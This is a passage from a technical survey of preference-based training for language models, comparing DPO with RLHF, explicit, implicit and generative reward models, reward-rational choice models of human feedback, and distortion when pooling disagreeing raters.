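To test the claim, suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 10% and the rejected one 90%, with β at 1 and a reward difference of 1. Then $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −2.20, which is below −1, so the condition fails. RLHF multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $e$, from 0.11 to 0.30, which raises its probability to 23%. Under Bradley–Terry, 73% of judges choose that response, and DPO's loss is lowest when $\sigma(\delta-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})=0.73$. At that point $\delta$ is 1 higher than $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so DPO also gives the preferred response 23%.

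The methods therefore share an optimum even though the condition fails. The condition determines whether the response people prefer is the more likely one at that optimum. Lowering β below about 0.46 makes the preferred response more likely under both methods.

The proof goes wrong because its two halves use different labels. To show that the condition is sufficient, Yang and colleagues substitute $\pi^*$ into the Bradley–Terry formula and observe that it maximizes the likelihood of the judges' choices. This argument requires labels in both orders, in Bradley–Terry proportions, but doesn't require the inequality. To show that the condition is necessary, they raise $\delta$ slightly above its value at $\pi^*$ and find that DPO's loss falls, but they count only the label that favours the preferred response.

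In the example, raising $\delta$ by 0.2 lowers the loss on the favourable label by 0.05 and raises the loss on the opposite label by 0.15. Since 73% of labels are favourable and 27% are not, the average loss rises by about 0.004, and $\pi^*$ remains the minimum. If the dataset contained only the favourable label, the loss would fall for every pair, whether or not the inequality held. So whether the dataset contains both labels or only the favourable one, the inequality does not separate the cases where the methods agree from those where they differ.

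An appendix to their paper offers a stronger reading. It concedes that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and attributes the difference to how the loss treats a recorded pair. With one label per pair, DPO's loss always falls as $\delta$ rises, so no finite margin minimizes it, while the RLHF optimum for the true reward has a finite margin that may be negative. This is correct, but it is the problem with unanimous labels that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified, and it also arises when the reference policy is good. If the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 90%, RLHF with β = 1 raises it to 96%, while DPO on unanimous labels pushes it toward 100%. An unregularized reward model has the same problem.

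Yang and colleagues warn that DPO's loss can fall while the model still prefers the rejected response, so the loss curve doesn't show whether the preference has changed. They add that the gradient weakens as a pair's margin over the reference grows, so training may stall before the preference changes. With β at 0.1 and $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at −2.2, the weight on the gradient falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 by the time the responses are equally likely. With $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at −47, it falls to 0.009.

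Such values are common. On a version of UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues found that $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 47, and that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition at β = 0.1. Much of the spread could reflect length, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response usually has a much lower one, whatever its quality. The violations therefore don't show that the model has bad preferences on nearly half the pairs.

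Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for large $\delta$ to the RLHF objective. In the resulting loss, the preferred response must beat the rejected one by an extra margin of

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

As printed, this margin is extremely large for ordinary text. A 100-token response with an average token probability of 0.5 has $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\approx10^{30}$, so with the paper's setting of γ = 0.25, the loss would push the two responses in every pair apart at full strength throughout training. The paper's code may use per-token probabilities instead.

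CPO's advantage over DPO was modest in the standard set-up and larger with a bad reference policy. In the standard set-up, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and DPO won 28.9%. To create a bad reference policy, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, another test of conversational ability, were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that CPO performs better than DPO when the reference policy is bad. But it doesn't support the claim that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because the experiment didn't include RLHF, and CPO's objective differs from RLHF's by design.

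## Explicit, implicit and generative reward models

The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", rests partly on a result that follows from DPO's derivation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, up to a constant for each prompt, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, so an unrestricted policy can take the place of any reward model.

The second fact runs in the other direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states it as a lemma: every policy is optimal, under the KL penalty, for its own implicit reward. To check this, put the implicit reward $\hat r$ into the formula for the optimum:

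$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \pi(y).$$

Nothing in this line depends on preferences or training. It holds just as well for a model trained to write insults, as long as the reference policy could also produce them. So the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that it reflects what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reads the subtitle more modestly, as saying that DPO still involves reward modelling, with the log-ratio now serving as the reward model. Experiments are needed to determine how well it serves that purpose.

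### Three ways to read out a score

Developers get scores from language models in three main ways.

| Form | Score for a response | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring head (explicit) | $u\cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ is the network's hidden vector at the end of the response and $u$ is a trained vector | Logistic loss on the difference between two scores |
| Implicit reward | $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ | The same logistic loss |
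| Generative | The probability of "Yes" when asked whether the response is good, or a written verdict | Raising "Yes" for preferred responses and "No" for rejected ones, or no special training |

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, differing only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model, trained in the first stage of RLHF, uses a scoring head to compute the reward from one vector that summarizes the whole response. The implicit model, trained by DPO, adds up the log-ratios of the individual tokens.

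### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on data unlike the training set. They trained both kinds from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets, and measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scored higher.

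On new pairs from the training dataset, the two forms were about even, with the scoring head ahead in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%, but by a modest margin. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the scoring head led by 2.8 percentage points on the other datasets and had no lead on the original one. It also did better when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, to ones written by Llama-3-8B.

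Lin and colleagues then used each form to produce training data for Gemma-2B. The model generated eight responses to each new prompt, and DPO trained it on the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. Two rounds raised its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 10.1% to 13.9% with the scoring head and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

They tuned the two forms separately, so the implicit reward trained for twice as many epochs at a lower learning rate. These settings could account for some of the difference. There were also exceptions, such as when Gemma-2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena. There the implicit reward was more accurate on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, with 60.1% accuracy against 56.3%.

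### Does scoring a response require being able to write it?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the generation–verification gap does not explain the difference between explicit and implicit reward models. The proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model might have to learn to produce good responses before it can recognize them, because raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability relative to the reference policy.

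A correct ranking needs only a positive margin, so a policy can rank answers correctly and still rarely produce a correct one. Suppose the task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex of a graph once and returns to the start, and the reference policy picks orderings of the vertices at random. If a graph with 10 vertices has only one such cycle, 20 of the 3.6 million orderings trace it. A policy that makes those 20 $e\approx2.7$ times as likely relative to the rest ranks every correct ordering above every incorrect one, but it still produces a correct one only about once in 67,000 attempts.

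Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs of this size. On new graphs, the implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect orderings 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scoring head, but the same model generated no correct cycles. This doesn't refute the argument by Shi and colleagues that policies are more often misspecified than reward models, because their argument concerns the policy that training produces, not the accuracy of a reward.

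### How a reworded response can reverse the ranking

The explanation they propose instead is that implicit rewards depend heavily on the particular tokens in a response. They reach it by asking how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response. If the step changes only the scoring head and leaves the rest of the network fixed, the change is proportional to

$$h_{\mathrm{new}}\cdot(h_w-h_l).$$

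Training an explicit reward model on a preference pair raises a new response's reward if its hidden vector is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it uses. For an implicit reward model, the formula for the change in reward has a term for every pair of tokens, and a term's sign can depend on whether the two tokens are identical.

A small example shows the consequence. A prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the reference policy gives "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope" 25% each. The training data contain one comparison, in which "Yes" beats "No". Let the hidden vector behind the scoring head be a single number for how strongly a word expresses agreement, and let training set $u$ to 1. In the policy, training raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1 (a logit is the number that the network converts into a probability).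 With β at 1, the scores are:

| Response | Scoring head | Policy's probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.0 | 53% | 0.76 |
| No | −1.0 | 7% | −1.24 |
| Sure | 0.9 | 20% | −0.24 |
| Nope | −0.9 | 20% | −0.24 |

Both models have a margin of 2 on the training pair, so they have the same loss. But the scoring head puts "Sure" well above "Nope", while the implicit reward is the same for both. The implicit reward for "Sure" has even fallen, because probabilities sum to 1 and some of its probability moved to "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed hidden vectors and one-token responses, the implicit reward is equal for any two responses missing from the training data, however long training lasts.

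With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie. Suppose the policy is trained to prefer "Yes, absolutely" to "No, never". Before training, the reference policy splits evenly between "absolutely" and "definitely" after "Yes", and between "never" and "hardly" after "No". Training raises "absolutely" to 80%, which leaves 20% for "definitely", and lowers "never" to 20%, which leaves 80% for "hardly". If the network generalizes to similar first words, so that it predicts the same second words after "Sure" as after "Yes", and after "Nope" as after "No", then "Sure, definitely" gets an implicit reward of −1.16 and "Nope, hardly" gets 0.23. The policy therefore ranks the reworded disagreement above the reworded agreement.

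Razin and colleagues produced this reversal in real models. They wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement, and tested them on paraphrases. The scoring heads and the implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the scoring heads were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit rewards had learned to rank almost every pair backwards. Generative reward models that output "Yes" or "No" did as well as the scoring heads. With only eight distinct responses, training repeatedly updated the models on the same few tokens, which probably made the effect unusually large.

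They then used ordinary preference datasets and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
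| RewardMATH (math) | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The most striking result is in the fifth row, where both forms had almost mastered the training task, but on math problems from another source one stayed near-perfect while the other fell to chance accuracy. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and when they trained the scoring head on the hidden vectors of every token, so neither of those differences explains it.

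In the third row, the implicit reward is instead ahead by 10 points. Reliance on surface tokens explains why the scoring head has no advantage on a new subject, but not why it does worse, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite with Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, where the scoring head led by 83.0% to 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. On new UltraFeedback pairs, they had found gaps of less than 3 points, while Razin and colleagues found gaps of more than 10. The evidence that implicit rewards handle rewording badly is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which form transfers better to new subjects.

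A scoring head also did better than an implicit reward on *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of prompts for which only one of four differently styled responses is suitable. For instance, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. A scoring head built on Tulu-3-8B picked the suitable response in 62.7% of pairs, and the implicit reward of the DPO model with the same base did so in 55.4%. This doesn't test the proposed mechanism, because Zhou and Li reworded the prompts and not the responses. The two implicit rewards they tested were fairly stable, ranking all four responses identically across three wordings of the prompt 56% and 59% of the time.

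Scoring heads have trouble with rewording too. *reWordBench* (2025) found that meaning-preserving changes could push the accuracy of leading reward models below chance. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, even to other kinds of change.

### Scoring heads against generative judges

Comparisons with generative models depend heavily on the benchmark. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench, a later benchmark, tests whether a model notices small errors and ignores attractive style. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), LDL-Reward-Gemma-2, a scoring model with 27 billion parameters, gets 95.0% on RewardBench and 71.1% on RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion, gets 93.7% and 82.6%. RewardBench is therefore no longer enough on its own, because it ranks LDL-Reward-Gemma-2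 higher even though that model scores 11.5 points lower on the harder RM-Bench.

The comparison also depends on model size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scoring models outperformed generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. On RMGAP, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, asked to rank all four responses at once, got 69.8% of pairs correct, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's 70.0%. But Qwen3's rankings were much less stable. They stayed the same 16% of the time when the prompt was reworded, compared with 58% for Skywork.

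How a developer asks for the judgement can matter as much as the choice of model. When Zhou and Li used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge, its accuracy was 66.8% as a "verifier", 58.2% when it ranked the four responses together and 43.8% when it rated each one separately. The last figure is below chance, probably because separate ratings often tie and the metric counts a tie as an error.

Some comparisons aren't possible. *CE-RM* (2026) could not report RewardBench 2 results for judges that compare two responses at a time, because that benchmark requires a score for each response. A judge's accuracy also reveals little about how it reached its verdicts. *R-Align* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks often can't distinguish sound reasoning from a superficial rule that happens to pick the right answer.

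The larger problem is that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. *RRC* (2026) trained scoring and generative models on the same preference data. The generative models ranked responses significantly better, but most of that advantage disappeared when their scores were used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that generative models learn to compare responses, while reinforcement learning requires a score for each one, which developers take from the probability of a verdict token.

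*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that which judge is better can even depend on how long training runs. A policy trained with a specially trained judge that reasons before answering peaked at an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge was at 542. Razin and colleagues also caution that accuracy isn't all that matters. They note that their scoring heads separated responses by wider margins than the implicit rewards did, which should help reinforcement learning.

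### Using a trained policy as a reward model

The common form has still been useful. Anyone with a DPO-trained model and its reference policy can score new responses without training another network. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the implicit reward improved the policy it came from, though by less than a separate scoring head did. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses its lemma to extend an analysis of biased reward models to DPO, which has no separate reward model.

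The form also gives a score for each part of a response. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the implicit reward is a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Each term can serve as a reward for one token, and adding the terms within a solution step gives a reward for that step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that developers can get step-by-step feedback this way from labels on whole responses, which are much cheaper to collect than human labels for every step.

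However, those labels constrain only the total reward. If a solution has two steps and the mistake is in the second, step rewards of 2 and 0 give the same loss as 0 and 2. Whether the network assigns the step rewards correctly depends on how it generalizes from other examples, and the paraphrase experiments give a reason to check those rewards before training on them.

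## Human feedback treated as one kind of choice

All the reward models compared so far learn from people's judgements of finished responses. People also reveal what they want when they demonstrate a task, give an instruction or stop a machine. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose one formula for all these kinds of feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*.

They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. A *grounding function* $\psi$ maps each option to a trajectory, which is a course of behaviour by the robot or model. The person then picks better options with exponentially higher probability:

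$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward of a trajectory, and $\kappa$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. (The original paper writes β for $\kappa$, but β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) At $\kappa=0$ the person picks at random, and when $\kappa$ is large they almost always pick the best option. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

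### A comparison, a demonstration and an off switch

Suppose a household robot can reach the kitchen by crossing a rug or going around it, or it can stand still. It initially assigns a probability of one half to its owner minding if it crosses the rug. Let $\kappa = 1$.

| | Cross the rug | Go around | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the owner minds | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward if the owner doesn't mind | 2 | 1 | 0 |

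In a comparison, the robot shows the owner two trajectories, and each option maps to itself. Suppose the owner prefers going around the rug to crossing it. The formula gives this choice a probability of $\sigma(2)=88\%$ if the owner minds the robot crossing the rug and $\sigma(-1)=27\%$ if not. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence that the owner minds rises from 50% to 77%. With two options and $\kappa=1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

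In a demonstration, the owner guides the robot around the rug. Nobody lists the options, so the robot assumes that the owner could have shown it any of the three trajectories. The choice then has a probability of 67% if the owner minds and 24% if not, and the robot's confidence that the owner minds rises to 73%. The demonstration provides slightly less evidence about the rug than the comparison did, but it also indicates that the owner wants the robot to reach the kitchen. The comparison couldn't indicate this because both of its routes ended there.

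Switching the robot off is harder to interpret, because pressing a button has no reward of its own. The owner chooses between doing nothing, which maps to whatever the robot was about to do, and pressing the button, which maps to the trajectory so far followed by standing still. If the owner presses the button just before the robot crosses the rug, the probabilities of that choice are $\sigma(1)=73\%$ and $\sigma(-2)=12\%$, and the robot's confidence rises to 86%.

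The formula also covers language models. In SFT, a written answer counts as a choice from all possible responses. If we set $\kappa$ to 1 and define the reward of a response as $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the formula gives $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In this framework, demonstrations and preference pairs differ only in the options we assume the person had.

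### What the common form makes possible

Once every kind of feedback gives a probability, a developer can combine the feedback by multiplying the probabilities. The comparison, the demonstration and the button press together give odds of about 55 to 1, or 98%, that the owner minds the rug. Multiplying is valid only if the three choices are independent once the reward is fixed. If the owner misjudged the rug's condition on all three occasions, the robot would count one mistake three times.

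The formula also lets a robot work out which kind of feedback would give it the most information. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first and comparisons became more informative later. Earlier researchers had chosen the same order by hand.

The options a person passes up also carry information. If the owner watches the robot cross the rug and leaves the switch alone, the robot's confidence that the owner minds should fall from 50% to 23%. Instructions work the same way. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted that would probably have told it to stay put.

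Some methods had to change to fit the formula. One earlier method infers preferences from the state of a room. For example, an unworn carpet suggests that people avoid walking on it. The method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced the room. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those histories and put the average in the exponent, which gives a different answer. They acknowledge this, but the common form still results partly from changing the methods, as it did when Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to ORPO.

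For a single set of options, the formula can fit any choice probabilities above zero if each reward is the logarithm of the option's probability, divided by $\kappa$. The formula becomes informative when the same rewards must explain choices from different sets. It then implies, for instance, that adding a third option can't change the odds between the first two.

### When the model of the person is wrong

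The owner's silence about the rug is evidence only if the owner was watching. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

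In their simulations, such errors usually made no difference to what the robot did, and the median loss of reward was zero for every type of error. But some cases were very bad. In one, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, and so never thought of a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed that the person had rejected this route, so it learned a badly wrong reward. In the worst case, the person's best available option is the worst one in the set the robot imagines, so when the person picks it, the robot learns the opposite of the true reward.

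Nobody can remove errors of this kind completely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. Learning the model of the person from data doesn't avoid the problem. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that degenerate solutions are always available to an algorithm that learns the reward and the model of the person together and favours simple explanations.

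In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to how much a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour matters. The pessimistic theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions. For any dataset, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, yet the inferred reward parameters are off by more than 70% of the greatest possible distance. The proof changes the person's behaviour only in a tiny interval around each action in the dataset. This barely affects the overall distribution of actions, but it changes the likelihood of the ones the algorithm sees.

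Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a dataset so precisely. The optimistic theorem rules them out by requiring the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ the true one, KL the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model, and $c$ the degree of concavity. Hong and colleagues call this a linear bound, but it is linear in the squared error. Halving the divergence therefore lowers the bound on the distance itself by only 29%. With a divergence of 0.01 and a $c$ of 0.1, the distance could still be 0.45.

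Their experiments were more encouraging than this bound. Ten people played a game in which they landed a spacecraft, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred landing site became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved their assumed model of the players from near-perfect play towards how people really played.

Still, the standard model may not be close enough to begin with. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which assuming the exponential formula for people who didn't follow it did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead will take a small nearby reward without seeing a larger one further off. A robot that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same.

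### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The person could also be judging something other than reward. In robotics, people often compare short clips of behaviour, and the usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look at *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

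$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\big(\text{summed reward}+V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that perfect behaviour would collect from that point on.

Suppose a crash scores −100 points and a scrape scores −5. In one clip, a car on an open road turns towards a wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape, the best outcome still possible. The summed rewards are 0 and −5, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip. The regrets are 100 and 0, so the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second, as most people presumably would.

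Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences. The regret model had a test loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person actually made. The regret model's advantage is real but small, and both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

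Summed reward, though the wrong model, still often worked. With about 180 preferences or more, both summed reward and regret always led to near-optimal policies, although regret usually did slightly better. This defence of summed reward is weaker because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it, and without that batch it did worse than a random policy.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain why it can be harmless for an algorithm to assume that people judge by summed reward when they actually judge by regret. The algorithm then learns a score for each action that is 0 for the best action in any situation and negative for the others. Even if someone mistakes these scores for rewards, the best policy is still to take the best action every time. But if estimation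 errors make the scores along a loop add up to more than zero, the policy can keep circling the loop to collect reward.

The two models coincide for single answers from a language model. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows either, so the $V^*$ terms cancel or vanish. The models can differ in longer conversations, where a response can be good because of what it makes possible later.

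### What feedback leaves undetermined

Even a correct model of the person and unlimited data may not determine the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards remain indistinguishable under each kind of feedback. They also show that people who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about the reward than people who never do.

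To see why, suppose a gamble offers equal chances of a win and a loss, where the loss is worth −1 and declining the gamble is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 1.1 but not if it is worth 0.9. A person who never errs prefers the win to declining and declining to the loss in both cases, so these comparisons can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the win over declining 75% of the time if the win is worth 1.1 and 71% of the time if it is worth 0.9, so enough labels will distinguish the two cases.

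This works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern. If people err 10% of the time however large the reward gap is, a Bradley–Terry model will estimate every gap as 2.2. This matters for RLHF because it balances the size of each reward gap against the KL penalty.

Skalse and colleagues also point to a limit on the benefits of combining feedback. Two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each settles something the other leaves open. But most of the sources they study leave similar things open when they come from the same environment.

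### Pooling people who disagree

The evidence for the simple choice model comes mostly from settings with one true reward. Knox and colleagues, for example, taught all their subjects the same reward. But preference datasets for language models combine choices from people who want different things, and a reward model fits a single set of scores to all those choices.

Suppose 60% of people value response A over response B by 2, and 40% value B over A by 10. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins

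$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-10)\approx 53\%$$

of the pooled comparisons. But on average people value B more, by $0.4\times10-0.6\times2=2.8$. The reward model gives A a lead of 0.11, and RLHF with β at 0.1 and an even reference policy then produces A 76% of the time.

This happens because a comparison can count for at most one vote. The 40% would choose B almost every time if they preferred it by 5, so preferring it by 10 adds almost nothing. No test of the reward model's accuracy would expose the problem, because the model predicts the pooled choices perfectly. A population in which everyone preferred A by only 0.11 would produce the same data.

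One can object that the average is the wrong goal or has no clear meaning. In this model, "valuing B by 10" means choosing it very consistently, so a careful rater who gives the same answer every time would count as caring more than a distracted one. Anyone who thinks each person should have an equal vote will be content with A.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) accept the average as the goal and ask how far a method can fall short of it. They scale everyone's values to lie between 0 and 1 and define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. On this scale, with $\kappa$ at 10, A is worth 0.12 on average and B is worth 0.40, so always answering A falls short by a factor of 3.3.

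If each person supplies only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most $D^2$.

| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, $D$ | Upper bound for RLHF, $D^2$ |
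|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The top row supports the simple choice model. When people choose noisily, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so vote shares come close to measuring average value.

Limiting the distance from the reference policy can make RLHF much worse. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 and all but one person in 5,000 value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the rest value only B, at 1. On average A is worth 500 times as much as B, and it wins 73% of direct comparisons with B. But if nearly every comparison in the dataset involves C, the reward model ranks A and B mainly by how often they beat C. B beats C 2.5 times in 10,000 and A does so 2.2 times, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the distance limit stops RLHF from moving far towards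 C, and RLHF shifts probability to B instead.

The worst case of this kind grows exponentially with $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues show that the same worst case applies to DPO, because DPO and RLHF are equivalent in their setting. Gopalan and colleagues had found that the mix of comparisons affects DPO but not RLHF with an accurate reward model. In the setting Gölz and colleagues study, no single reward model can be accurate for everyone, and the mix affects both methods. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the dataset and the reference policy. It is an open question whether RLHF can fail this badly when the comparisons are sampled from the reference policy itself.

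In more recent work, Dong and colleagues (2026) split the excess error of score-based models into a part due to limited representation and a part due to cycles in pooled preferences, as reported by Wills and colleagues. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion for groups within the population rather than for the population as a whole.

### Cycles and the Nash equilibrium

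No reward function can match majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, yet such a cycle can arise even if every individual is consistent. Take three groups of equal size:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to group 1 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to group 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Value to group 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average value | 7.3 | 2 | 2 |

With $\kappa$ at 1, A beats B in 63% of pooled comparisons, B beats C in 59%, and C beats A in 59%. But A still has by far the highest average value, so a cycle doesn't mean there is no best response.

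Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares responses in pairs rather than scoring each one. It estimates how often people prefer one response to another, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. The policy and its rivals must all stay within the same KL distance of the reference policy. Without that limit, the method is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

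Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is never more than $D$, the best possible guarantee, whichever pairs the dataset contains. The proof is short. Let $U$ be average value on the scale from 0 to 1. They show that the rate at which one policy beats another, minus one half, is at most

$$\kappa\left(\tfrac14\,U(\text{first})-\tfrac{1}{4D}\,U(\text{second})\right).$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average value. The expression is therefore at least zero for that pair, so the best policy's average value is at most $D$ times the Nash policy's.

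This guarantee covers the worst case, and RLHF can do better in particular cases. For the three groups, the Nash policy answers A 30% of the time, B 28% and C 42%, for an average value of 3.6. If all pairs are equally common and there is no KL penalty, RLHF always answers A, which has the highest overall win rate, for an average value of 7.3.

Nash learning also ignores how strongly people feel. In the 60/40 example, A wins 53% of comparisons, so the Nash policy always answers A, as RLHF does without a KL penalty. When preferences are cyclic, a majority would have preferred a different answer no matter which one the policy gives.

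It also needs a lot of data, because it relies on a win rate for every pair. If two responses each make up one in 10,000 of those sampled for comparison, they will be paired with each other about twice in 100 million comparisons. A reward model can estimate their order from how often each beats more common responses, though the case of A, B and C shows how wrong that estimate can be.

Collecting several comparisons from each person could recover some of the information that pooling loses. If each person's choices vary as Bradley–Terry predicts, asking everyone to compare A and B many times would show that 60% of people choose A 88% of the time and the other 40% almost never choose it. These rates would reveal how strongly each group prefers its choice. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it, and then the extra labels wouldn't show how strong their preferences are.

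## Preference losses and reinforcement learning written as one update

Whatever feedback developers collect, training has to turn it into changes to the network's parameters. One formula describes those changes for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning alike:

$$\text{update}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{source}}\big[w\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

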